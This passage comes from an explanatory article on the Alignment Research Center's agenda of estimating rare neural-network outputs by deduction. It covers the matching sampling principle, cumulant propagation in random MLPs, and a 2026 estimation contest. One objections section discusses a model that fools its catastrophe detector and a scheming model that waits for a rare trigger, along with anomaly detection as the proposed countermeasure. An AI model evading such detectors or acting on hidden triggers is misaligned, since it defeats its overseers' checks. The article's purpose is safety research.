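| colon | 279 | 127 | 58 | 6 |
| if | 212 | 363 | 47 | 15 |

QLD now beats both importance-sampling methods on all four distributions. The new method does even better here, but QLD beats it on hexadecimal characters in the two larger models. QLD also wins overall when the loss penalizes underestimates heavily, because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu trace this bias to the assumption that the two parts of the activations are independent. QLD makes the parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other.

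The independence assumption therefore looks more useful than it did in 2024, although part of QLD's advantage is that it doesn't return 0. The new ranking does not show that deduction works, because multilevel splitting draws samples from a distribution fitted to observed activations and, like QLD, does not explain why the network produces a token. The models in these experiments have at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold at modern scale.

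### Objections to the plan

ARC itself raises the problem that a model smarter than the catastrophe detector could fool it. Training would then reward the model for catastrophes that the detector misses. ARC's answer is to add mechanistic anomaly detection. Let A(x) be 1 if the detector reports no catastrophe on input x for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. Instead of minimizing the expected value of C(M(x)), training would minimize that of

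max( C(M(x)), A(x) ),

so a model could get a low loss only by appearing safe for the usual reason. This answer is only as good as mechanistic anomaly detection itself.

Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, raises several further objections in *Low Probability Estimation*. One is that the choice of input distribution is unclear. People care most about the inputs a model will receive in use, but correlations among those inputs come from the world, so the model's weights may not reveal them. Suppose a model fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 samples. The probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹² if they are independent, but 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher, if they always occur together.

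ARC replies that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the correlation is somewhere in its weights, and an explanation of the model should include it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it means giving up most everyday uses, since a model usually doesn't know how often something will set off its own odd behaviour. He also says he never understood the phrase "what the model knows", despite trying hard while at ARC. If it means the probability a scheming model assigns to its own signal to act, finding that probability is just the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

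In 2026 an ARC researcher answered more specifically that ARC would learn simple facts about the data by prediction, much as the model does, and then deduce how the model behaves from those facts and the model's weights. ARC has not prioritised this part of the work, because it first wants to explain networks whose inputs are fully specified.

Matolcsi is more hopeful about training the model to lower the estimate, without trusting the estimate as a forecast. He thinks much simpler tools than ARC's might already be useful for this. But someone still has to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the model might fail, without knowing any specific input on which it would. Hilton's suggestion of randomizing the unknown details helps only if the engineers know roughly what kind of situation to describe. Training may also change the weights in ways that lower the estimate without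 making the model safer.

A strategic model's failure could also depend on a condition so improbable under any distribution written in advance that the estimated probability of failure would be too small to affect training. ARC acknowledges this problem and says the search would have to include distributions that nobody can efficiently sample from. Hilton adds that one might define a distribution by a property of its inputs, such as having a hash that begins with many zeros, without being able to produce an example. Matolcsi knows of no worked-out solution, and an ARC researcher who replied to him counted this among the most serious objections.

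His biggest worry is that accurate estimates may be impossible for any realistic question. He imagines giving a chatbot ten random English words and estimating the probability that it writes at least a hundred words ending with a particular threat. The chatbot could get there through a huge number of stories, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

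The experiments don't address this worry because they covered only the next token after a string of independent tokens. ARC has since moved to simpler networks rather than longer outputs. By the time of his talk in October 2025, Hilton and his colleagues were studying MLPs with random weights. Wilson Wu and colleagues later estimated the probabilities of some rare events in such networks without sampling.

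## The conjecture that deduction can match sampling

By 2025, ARC had two proposed uses for heuristic estimates and a list of properties that a good estimator should have, but it could not say when an estimator was good enough. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that ARC had no benchmark for judging its progress. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton says that ARC had worked on formal requirements for explanations, such as counting bits of surprise, but that its researchers found it hard to work out exactly why any particular requirement was necessary.

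That year ARC adopted Monte Carlo sampling as its benchmark. Sampling works on any function you can run, and a simple formula gives its typical error, so anyone can check whether another method does better. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation, can do at least as well as sampling with the same compute. It calls this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*.

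### A time limit and an error limit

Let M be an architecture, the fixed design of a network or other program, and let θ be its parameters, such as a network's weights. Together they define a function M_θ that turns an input x of n random bits into a number. In the safety application, M_θ would include both the model and the catastrophe detector, so its average output would be the probability of a catastrophe. The estimator G_M receives an explanation π, and the tolerance ε determines how accurate the estimate must be.

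ARC's first attempt at the principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G_M such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, and for every ε > 0:

- G_M(θ, π, ε) runs in time O( Time(M_θ) / ε² );
- ( G_M(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)] )² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)];
- G_M is mechanistic.

Time(M_θ) is the time one run of M_θ takes, and the O allows for a constant factor, so the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs. Var_x is the variance of the output over random inputs, and ε² times this variance is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² samples. For example, if ε = 0.01 and the output has a standard deviation of 2, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its estimate must be within 0.02 of the true average.

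Although M_θ takes random bits as input, it can represent a model applied to other kinds of data. For a classifier of animal pictures, for example, M_θ can contain a generator that turns random bits into pictures, followed by the classifier.

ARC limits the length of π because it wants to learn the explanation alongside the weights without slowing training much. ARC also thinks an explanation this short should be enough, because an object with much more structure than its own description can contain would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

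### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

This first version is flawed because the explanation π can simply contain the average output, and G_M can copy it. The estimate would then meet the time and error limits without any analysis of the network.

ARC's repair relies on the idea that an estimator that can use a network's structure should be able to answer many questions about it. The function now takes two inputs, a random *context* c and the usual x, and the estimator has to estimate the average over x for whichever c it receives. The error limit becomes

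E_c[ ( G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x[M_θ(c, x)] ].

The time limit and the requirement to be mechanistic stay the same. π has to be fixed before anyone picks c, so it would need to contain the answers for all possible contexts. Suppose a network with a million weights plays bridge, where c is its hand of 13 cards and x is the deal of the remaining cards. The estimator has to estimate the network's average score with a given hand. There are about 635 billion possible hands, far too many to list in an explanation roughly the size of the network.

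The limit applies to the average over contexts because no estimator could be expected to meet it for every context. M could treat c as the code of another program and run that program on x. To meet the limit for every c, the estimator would then have to handle even the most confusing program, with no advice about it, because π cannot depend on c.

### Explanations found during training

A useful explanation has to be findable as well as short. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain". It adds a training algorithm T and an explaining algorithm E. Both receive the same random seed s, which determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. T returns the parameters θ = T(s), and E returns the explanation π = E(s). For every architecture there should be an estimator G_M such that every T has a matching E that takes at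 most a constant factor longer than T, with

E_{c,s}[ ( G_M(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[ Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)] ].

As before, the estimator must be mechanistic and run in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²). Because E has the seed, it can follow all of training and build up the explanation as structure forms in the weights. If E took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe. The main version of the principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so that T can pick the worst possible parameters and E the most helpful explanation.

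This limit applies to the average error over training runs, so the estimate for a particular run could be much worse. At most 1% of runs and contexts can have a squared error more than a hundred times the limit, but a developer who trains one very large model would still want to know that its run is not among them.

Neither version requires the estimator to check that π is true. Suppose T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can track this process and record the result, but there may be no short proof of it from the finished weights. Making the explanations checkable would require giving the estimator more time, by a factor of about the length of θ, which ARC does not expect to be practical. Not checking π is a retreat from the 2022 estimator, which was supposed to handle arguments from anyone. Here the engineers run the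 explaining algorithm themselves and trust its output.

Because π has limited length, an explaining algorithm must decide what to include in it. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations*, calls this problem capacity allocation. He thinks solving it is crucial for explaining anything interesting and looks extremely hard. In a 2026 reply, ARC's side says the plan has since become much more concrete and no longer seems to need anything like capacity allocation.

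### What counts as mechanistic

The conjecture's content depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Without that word, the principle would be trivial, because Monte Carlo sampling already meets its own time limit and, on average, its own error limit.

Informally, a mechanistic estimator works by deduction and may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. In his overview for ARC, Winer applies this rule to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. If a unit in layer 6 and a unit in layer 8 rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not infer that they do so in general. The same holds if it first calculates the distribution of layer 4 activations mechanistically and then takes its 100 samples from that distribution.

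Winer is this strict because of deceptive alignment. Inspecting units one at a time would miss a deceptive plan, since the plan would be in how the units interact. He wants to divide the network into pieces that are each too simple to be harmful and that cannot "conspire". In many of ARC's algorithms, the final estimate is a sum of terms that nobody has reason to think are correlated.

A simple ban on random numbers would not separate mechanistic estimators from sampling. Wu points out that one can replace the random inputs of a sampling algorithm with the output of a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short seed into bits that look random, and average over every seed. This algorithm uses no randomness, but it still generalizes from the inputs it tried to those it did not. Conversely, a mechanistic estimator may use random numbers to decide which parts of a computation to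 examine.

In some cases, it is unclear whether sampling is allowed. To pass a covariance through a ReLU layer, covariance propagation needs two-dimensional integrals that have no exact formula but can be approximated by random sampling. Wu accepts this because a two-dimensional problem is small enough to explore thoroughly, although he admits that it makes the method less purely deductive. Winer's later rule, which applies to any object, seems to forbid it.

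ARC replies that it can manage without a definition for now. Hilton says in his talk that very few edge cases remain and that ARC's researchers can classify most algorithms with confidence by asking whether an algorithm ever generalizes without finding a reason. He agrees that a formal definition would make their work much easier and that outsiders cannot yet check the classification. This answer is reasonable for inventing algorithms, since one that beats sampling is valuable whatever it is called, but it is poor for a conjecture. While ARC's judgement decides which estimators count, nobody can prove the principle false or prove it true in general.

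### Prime factors up to 2^30

Winer illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimator with the *Liouville function* λ(i), which is +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average

S = (1/2³⁰) · ( λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰) ),

which is 0 if even and odd are equally common. There are about 1.07 billion terms, and suppose there is time to calculate only m of them. Both estimators can calculate the same m terms, even the same randomly chosen ones, and add them up. They differ only in what they divide by:

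- sampling estimate = (sum of the m values) / m;
- mechanistic estimate = (sum of the m values) / 2³⁰.

If m is 1,000 and the values add up to 40, the sampling estimate is 0.04 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004.

Dividing by m means assuming that the billion unchecked numbers are like the thousand checked ones. Dividing by 2³⁰ means assuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that knowing its value at one number doesn't help predict its value at another, so each checked number contributes its own value and each unchecked number contributes 0. Mathematicians have proved that λ is +1 about half the time, but not that its values at different numbers are unrelated.

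If both assumptions are right, the true average of a billion such values would typically be about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate would be off by about that much. The sampling estimate would typically be off by 0.03, a thousand times more.

But suppose that λ were replaced by a function that equals +1 for 90% of numbers, for a reason nobody had noticed. The true average would be 0.8, and a thousand samples would come close to it, but the mechanistic estimate would still be almost 0. Winer accepts that such an estimator can perform terribly without advice, and relies on the no-coincidence principle to supply an argument that would correct the estimate.

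### Why structure might be enough

ARC argues for the principle with a circuit that has 100 input bits. Treating the inputs of each gate as independent gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, which is too far from 0.5 to be chance. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. A mechanistic estimator can find the gap only if something in the circuit explains it.

The gates might share inputs, which would create correlations. If π describes these correlations, the estimator can reach 0.49 without running the circuit. This step relies on the no-coincidence principle to guarantee that such correlations exist, and it also assumes that an explanation about as long as the circuit can describe them. As the disagreement over reversible circuits showed, many complexity theorists would not accept even a limited form of this.

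Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations might give a 1 for no further reason. The explanation would consist only of the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator would spend its time running the combinations. If it had time for only 512, it would count each of the others as half a 1. On average over circuits of this kind, its squared error would be about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. This fourfold advantage would be larger if the estimator checked either fewer or more combinations and were compared with the same number of samples.

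Wu and colleagues state the general intuition that checking things blindly should never be better than deliberately choosing what to check. They extend the conjecture from Monte Carlo sampling to every estimation procedure, provided that the mechanistic estimator receives the history of any trained or selected parameters.

The original principle already partly achieves this. Suppose a cleverer sampler, such as importance sampling, turns random bits r into an estimate that is correct on average. We can treat the whole sampler as the architecture and r as its input. With ε = 1, the principle then implies that a mechanistic estimator can match the sampler's error in about the time of one run. The Alignment Research Center uses a similar trick to remove ε from the principle, defining a new architecture that runs M on m random inputs and averages the results. Setting ε = 1 for the new architecture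 then corresponds to ε² = 1/m for M. The trick is incomplete because a single estimator would have to work for every m, whereas the principle allows a different one for each architecture.

The intuition about blind checking leaves out the time it takes to use what one knows. An estimator has to compute a number from its explanation within the time limit, and calculating with a known structure can still be slow. ARC has met this difficulty even in problems that involve no explanation.

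In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than discovering it in the first place. He also states a stronger version of the conjecture, in which mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem as the available compute grows.

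### From matching to beating

Engineers can already sample, so an estimator that only matched sampling would add little to safety. ARC aims only to match sampling because it cannot expect to do better in every case. Some networks may have a large unstructured part left over even after their structure is known, as in the circuit with 1,024 combinations, and there no estimator can do much better than check as many cases as time allows. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling for all parameters will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

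This does not follow from the principle. Suppose, for example, that a model fails with probability 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator is given as much time as a million samples take, so that ε² is 10⁻⁶. The variance of the output is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the limit on squared error is about 10⁻²⁴, which allows an error of 10⁻¹². An estimator that always returned 0 would easily meet this limit, and so would one that returned 10⁻¹², a million times the true probability. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a combination lock that opens on a single combination. Estimating the chance that a random combination opens the lock as zero takes no work and gives a tiny squared error.

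The principle's guarantee is therefore weakest for the probabilities that low probability estimation is meant to measure. A mechanistic estimator might still do better than the guarantee, because it could match sampling across all networks only by using whatever structure they have, and that structure often determines the rare probabilities too. In ARC's example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, an estimator that finds this structure can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸ with little extra computation. This is a plausible reason for hope, but it needs evidence from structured networks, where ARC has the least.

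### Half-spaces

ARC began with a geometry problem: given k random vectors in n dimensions, estimate the fraction of directions that lie in all k of the half-spaces they define. The half-space defined by a vector v is the set of points x for which the dot product v · x is at least 0, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The fraction is also the probability that a random input activates every unit in a one-layer ReLU network with k units.

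Each half-space contains half of all directions, so the presumption of independence gives 2⁻ᵏ. But if there are two half-spaces whose vectors are 60° apart, their overlap is a wedge of 120° out of 360°, so the answer is 1/3 rather than 1/4.

ARC's algorithm keeps a polynomial that approximates the function equal to 1 inside the overlap so far and 0 outside it. In outline:

1. Start with the constant 1.
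2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next half-space's function, which is 1 inside and 0 outside.
3. Replace the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, measured by mean squared error.
4. Repeat for all k half-spaces, then calculate the average of the final polynomial exactly.

For the two vectors 60° apart, let d be 1 and let the coordinates of x be standard normal. The closest straight-line approximation to the first half-space's function is 0.5 + 0.40z, where z = v₁ · x and v₁ has length 1. Multiplying this by the second half-space's function and averaging gives

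0.5 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.40 × cos 60° = 0.33,

which is already very close to 1/3.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². With 100 dimensions and time for 10,000 samples, d is 2, and the polynomial has 5,151 coefficients. The main difficulty was speed, because linear regression, the obvious way to find the closest polynomial, takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, or 100 million steps per half-space in this example. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family whose members are uncorrelated under a normal distribution.

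Hilton reports a proof that the error shrinks at least as fast as sampling's as compute increases. He also reports an experiment in which it shrank slightly faster. He warns against reading much into which method had the lower error at a given point in the experiment, because the comparison counted one term of the polynomial as equal to one sample, although a term takes more compute.

### Random formulas and permanents

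ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the method to any function of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x),

where F is simple and c₁, …, c_k are random. For half-spaces, each c is a vector. In random satisfiability problems, each c is a clause such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and F is 1 if the assignment x of true and false values satisfies it. The average of M is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy all k clauses.

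A clause of three variables is true for 7/8 of assignments, so if we treat k clauses as independent, we estimate that (7/8)ᵏ of assignments satisfy all of them. With 20 variables and 50 clauses, that is about 1,300 of the roughly one million assignments. The estimate is inexact when clauses share variables. For example, "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or x₄ or x₅" can never both be false, so they are both true for 75% of assignments, slightly less than the 76.6% we would get by assuming independence.

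The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time, as it does for half-spaces, and keeps only part of the result after each step. Because the distribution of the remaining factors is known, it can keep the features of this partial product that most affect the final average. To find them, ARC uses linear algebra, treating functions as vectors and calculating the directions in which the product of the remaining factors is likely to have a large component. The algorithm keeps the part of the partial product along those directions and drops the rest.

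ARC has had mixed results with permanents. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products of its entries. If each entry is randomly 1 or −1, every product is also 1 or −1, and no two products are correlated. Matching sampling is then as easy as in the Liouville example, because an algorithm can calculate m of the products and count the others as 0. If the entries are randomly 0 or 1, the products are correlated, because a 0 in one cell makes every product that uses it 0. ARC's algorithm for this case is still worse than sampling by more than logarithmic factors. For half-spaces and satisfiability formulas, ARC's algorithms roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

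None of the solved problems has trained or worst-case parameters θ, so the estimators need no explanation π. This includes the problem in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which estimates a network's average output without running the network. These results support the claim that deduction can compete with sampling on random objects, which was far from obvious, but they do not test whether an explanation can account for structure that the estimator would otherwise miss. The closest to an exception is a method for satisfiability formulas in notes by Winer. It writes a function as a weighted sum of products of its inputs and allows weights of any size, as long as there are few of them and their signs are random.

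### Cases that remain open

Some slight variants of the half-space problem remain unsolved. In one, the vectors come from a normal distribution that favours some directions over others. ARC believes it has a solution when there is one favoured direction, but not in general. In another, a learning algorithm has adjusted the half-spaces to lower a loss. ARC has no solution for this variant and does not know whether an estimator would need an explanation in that case.

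Among random networks, the Alignment Research Center lists narrow MLPs, convolutional networks (which apply the same small set of weights across an image) and transformers as open cases. It expects random *recurrent networks* to be much harder. These apply the same weights repeatedly to their own output, and a large enough one can perform any computation, so interesting structure is more likely to arise by chance in them than in an MLP.

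The most general case is a universal computer, which treats θ as a program and runs it for up to a million steps. An estimator for this architecture would solve the main version of the principle for all the others, since any M_θ can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than θ. A version without advice, in which the program is random, is also hard, because as the estimator got more time it would have to converge on the right answer for every program. That includes the few programs with elaborate structure, and the estimator would have to discover that structure by itself.

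ARC suggests one route from random cases to structured ones, assuming that any structure that could mislead an estimator would also allow a shorter description of the program. Researchers would first build an estimator that works without advice on every program that can't be quickly rebuilt from a much shorter equivalent. For any other program, the advice π would be the shorter equivalent, and the estimator would analyze that instead. The train-and-explain version would also need a way to find the shorter program in about the time training takes, and ARC says it is unclear whether one exists.

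## Random neural networks: the proof, the experiments and the contest

ARC's strongest evidence that deduction can compete with sampling comes from wide MLPs with random weights. Wu and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. They prove that the algorithm needs less computation than sampling once the network is wide enough. In their experiments, it already outperforms sampling at width 256 for networks with only a few layers.

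Every layer in the networks has n units, and the input and output are also lists of n numbers. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is a common starting point for training, and it keeps the activations roughly the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the task is to estimate the average of each output.

The algorithm has to estimate the average output of a network with one particular set of weights. Much of the existing theory of wide networks instead averages over all possible weights. That would make this task trivial, because the weights in the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average over all networks is 0. A single network's average output is usually not 0, and it depends on all of the weights.

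### A network with two hidden units

Covariance propagation, which treats the sums entering each layer as jointly normal, is the natural first attempt. A tiny network illustrates its error. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs, and let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, output = ReLU( ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) ).

Both h₁ and h₂ have mean 0 and variance 2, and they are independent. After the first ReLU, each has mean 0.564 and variance 0.682, so the difference D between the two outputs has mean 0 and variance 1.363. The calculation so far is exact, apart from rounding.

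Covariance propagation treats D as normal, so it estimates the average of ReLU(D) as the standard deviation of D divided by √(2π), which is 1.168 / 2.507, or about 0.466.

But D is not normal. A quarter of the time both units are off and D is 0. Half the time exactly one unit is on, and the absolute value of D averages 1.128. In the remaining quarter both are on, and it averages 0.935. The overall average is 0.798. Because D is symmetric around 0, the average of ReLU(D) is half of that, 0.399, or exactly 1/√(2π). So the normal approximation is 17% too high.

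Higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal, since a normal distribution has none above the second. The third cumulant of D is 0 because D is symmetric, and its fourth cumulant κ₄ is 2.24. For a symmetric variable with standard deviation σ, the first correction to the normal estimate is

E[ReLU(D)] ≈ (σ / √(2π)) · (1 − κ₄ / 24σ⁴).

Here κ₄/σ⁴ is 1.20, so the estimate falls from 0.466 to 0.442. That removes about a third of the error.

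The normal approximation is much more accurate for a wider network. Suppose that D is the sum of 128 independent differences of this kind, scaled down so that its variance is still 1.363. By the central limit theorem, D is then close to normal. The ratio κ₄/σ⁴ falls from 1.20 to 1.20/128, or about 0.009, and the approximation's error falls from 0.067 to about 0.0002.

Units in the later layers of a real network are not independent, so Wu and colleagues had to prove that the higher cumulants still shrink. In a random network of width n, the covariance of two different units is typically of size 1/√n, and the third cumulant of three units is of size 1/n. In general, each extra unit in the group divides the typical size by another √n. But when every unit in a group appears an even number of times, the cumulant is larger by a factor of √n, and the algorithm has to treat these groups separately.

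### From one layer to the next

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. It tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K, so with K = 1 it tracks only means, and with K = 2 it also tracks covariances. In each layer it carries these cumulants through a weight matrix and then through the nonlinear function.

Multiplying by a weight matrix is simple, because each new quantity is a weighted sum of the old ones. Its mean is the same weighted sum of the old means, and its higher cumulants are weighted sums of the old cumulants of the same order. This step is exact but takes a lot of computation, because at width 256 there are 65,536 pairs of units and about 16.8 million triples.

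The nonlinear function is harder. Wu and colleagues rewrite it as a *Hermite expansion*, a sum of the same Hermite polynomials that ARC used for half-spaces. For a standard normal input z, the ReLU becomes

ReLU(z) = 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1) + …

If two units receive standard normal inputs with covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is then

0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

For two different units at width 256, c is typically about 1/16. The first term alone gives 0.0156, 2% too low, and the error shrinks as the width grows. For larger K, a general formula adds up one term for each way of linking the units through their cumulants, and the algorithm leaves out the terms that should be small.

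A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, and in that case c equals 1. The first term then gives 0.25, but the true variance is 0.34. Widening the network does not reduce this error, because c is still 1. The error would spread through the later layers and spoil the estimates.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by using *power cumulants*. Whenever a unit appears more than once in a group, they expand the corresponding power of the ReLU instead of multiplying the expansions of the ReLU itself. For the variance, they calculate the average of ReLU(z)² directly, which is exactly 0.5. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.16, leaves 0.34.

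The algorithm makes a second adjustment when K is odd. In that case, the cumulants of order K + 1 in which every unit appears an even number of times are too large to ignore, but the algorithm stores only their sum. For K = 1, the version that takes the least computation, it therefore tracks each unit's mean and the layer's total variance.

Wu and colleagues tested the two adjustments by running the algorithm without them. As their analysis had predicted, the mean squared error then stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. ARC says it found these seemingly minor adjustments only because it had made beating sampling its goal.

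The *factorized* version saves time by storing the cumulants more compactly. For K of 3 or more, the full table of order K has nᴷ entries, but Wu and colleagues found a form with about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers that can be maintained through every step. This cuts the running time by a factor of about n without changing the final estimate. The saving shrinks with depth because the factorized version's running time grows with the square of the number of layers, while the basic version's grows linearly.

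### What the theorems guarantee

Each run of a network of width n takes about n² steps, so sampling, which uses 1/ε² runs, takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about cumulant propagation. In both, the number of hidden layers is fixed, the nonlinear functions are polynomials, and n grows. The target ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

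- The basic version reaches a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), which matches sampling.
- If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², the factorized version reaches the same error in time O(n/ε²), which beats sampling by a factor of n.

The proof depends on the sizes of the cumulants. Tracking them up to order K leaves a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ, and the basic version takes time of order nᴷ⁺¹. This would beat sampling at an error of exactly 1/nᴷ, but K must be a whole number. Someone who needs an error slightly below 1/n² has to spend the time for K = 3 and gets more accuracy than they need. In the worst case, the extra time cancels the whole advantage over sampling.

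These are averages over random weights, so the error for a particular network could be much larger. The theorems also do not apply to a network of fixed width when the required accuracy keeps increasing. They do not strictly cover the ReLU either, since it is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues believe a longer proof would extend to it. In their experiments with ReLU networks of 4 hidden layers, the error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ at large widths.

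Fixing the depth is the most important restriction. The constants hidden in the O can grow quickly with the number of hidden layers L. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, measured relative to the variance of the output, is at most about

c_K · (L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K depends only on K. Their measurements at width 256 roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 8 when K = 3, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth at all. For any fixed depth, cumulant propagation still wins at a large enough width, but the theorems give no guarantee if depth and width grow together.

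### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested five random networks for each setting, with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion inputs, far more than any method in the comparison could use. They measured computation in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

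With 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions had an error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of FLOPs. With 4 hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With 8 hidden layers, they started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. The method also did poorly in narrow networks, where raising K could increase the error. Results for two other common nonlinear functions, GELU and tanh, were similar.

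To compare cumulant propagation with a stronger method than ordinary random sampling, Wu and colleagues also tried *quasi-Monte Carlo* sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would. It improved on random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did in shallow networks.

The advantage is smaller in practice than these figures suggest. The reported FLOPs leave out repeated work in the actual code, such as storing the covariance of units 3 and 7 twice, once in each order. The code also spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run inefficiently. On modern graphics processors it still took less time than sampling for 2 hidden layers, but ARC acknowledges that it often takes longer. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this. That is plausible, because most of the counted operations are matrix multiplications,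 which hardware performs efficiently.

### Rare events and training

Estimating low probabilities is the more relevant test for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a check of whether its input exceeded 3, so the average output became the probability of an unusual event. They used networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and 205 random seeds. They ran the factorized version with K = 3, which took about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 samples.

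That many samples can hardly detect events rarer than about one in 5,700. For probabilities 100 times lower, about one in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a typical relative error below 30%. It outperformed every alternative until the probabilities fell to around one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than always answering zero.

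One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the last input from samples and assumed a normal distribution. Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better, so the third cumulant carries useful information about the tail. Cumulant propagation did better than both because it calculated the third cumulant more accurately than sampling could.

This is better than the matching sampling principle requires, since an estimate of 0 would meet its error limit. But these events are rare only because they lie in the tail of a nearly normal quantity. ARC worries most about a failure that happens only when several detectors in a trained network are all active at once. That failure could depend on a particular arrangement of weights that such an expansion would miss.

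Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network. In ordinary *distillation*, a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs on sampled inputs. In *mechanistic distillation*, the student learns from an estimate of the average loss and sees no inputs at all. If A is an output of the teacher and B the matching output of the student, the average loss is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

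Covariance propagation estimates every term on the right. Wu and colleagues estimated the covariance between the two networks by stacking them into one larger network that feeds both halves the same input. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower it.

The teacher had width 16, the student had width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than one trained in the ordinary way on batches of 36 samples, which takes about the same compute per step. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Its errors are also in the same direction at every step, whereas sampling errors tend to cancel out over many steps. The experiment shows that training on such an estimate is possible, but the networks were too small for the result to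 be much evidence about larger ones.

### A contest open to every method

In May 2026, ARC launched a contest with the company AIcrowd, asking outsiders to improve on its algorithm. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allows any method, including sampling, but ARC expected the best possible algorithms for this problem to be mechanistic and avoid sampling entirely. ARC admitted that its own methods broke down as networks got deeper, and it was very confident that they could be improved significantly.

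Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each unit. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the score is the mean squared error in the last layer, multiplied by the share of the FLOP budget that the program used. That share has a minimum value, so an inaccurate program can't win by using very little compute. For the final ranking, the organizers run each team's chosen program on previously unseen networks.

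The organizers made the networks four times as deep between rounds, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | FLOP budget per network | Approximate cost of factorized K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 0.6 of the budget |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2 times the budget |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 4 times the budget |

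The last column is calculated for each round from the leading terms of the operation counts in Wu and colleagues' paper. Each round's budget is enough to run the network on about 65,000 samples. ARC's factorized method with K = 3 fitted comfortably into the warm-up budget, and ARC reported that the best warm-up entries appeared to be variants of this method combined with small learned networks. The method no longer fitted in Phase 1, but ARC expected the greater depth to favour entries with a more thorough mechanistic analysis.

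### Sampling wins at 32 layers

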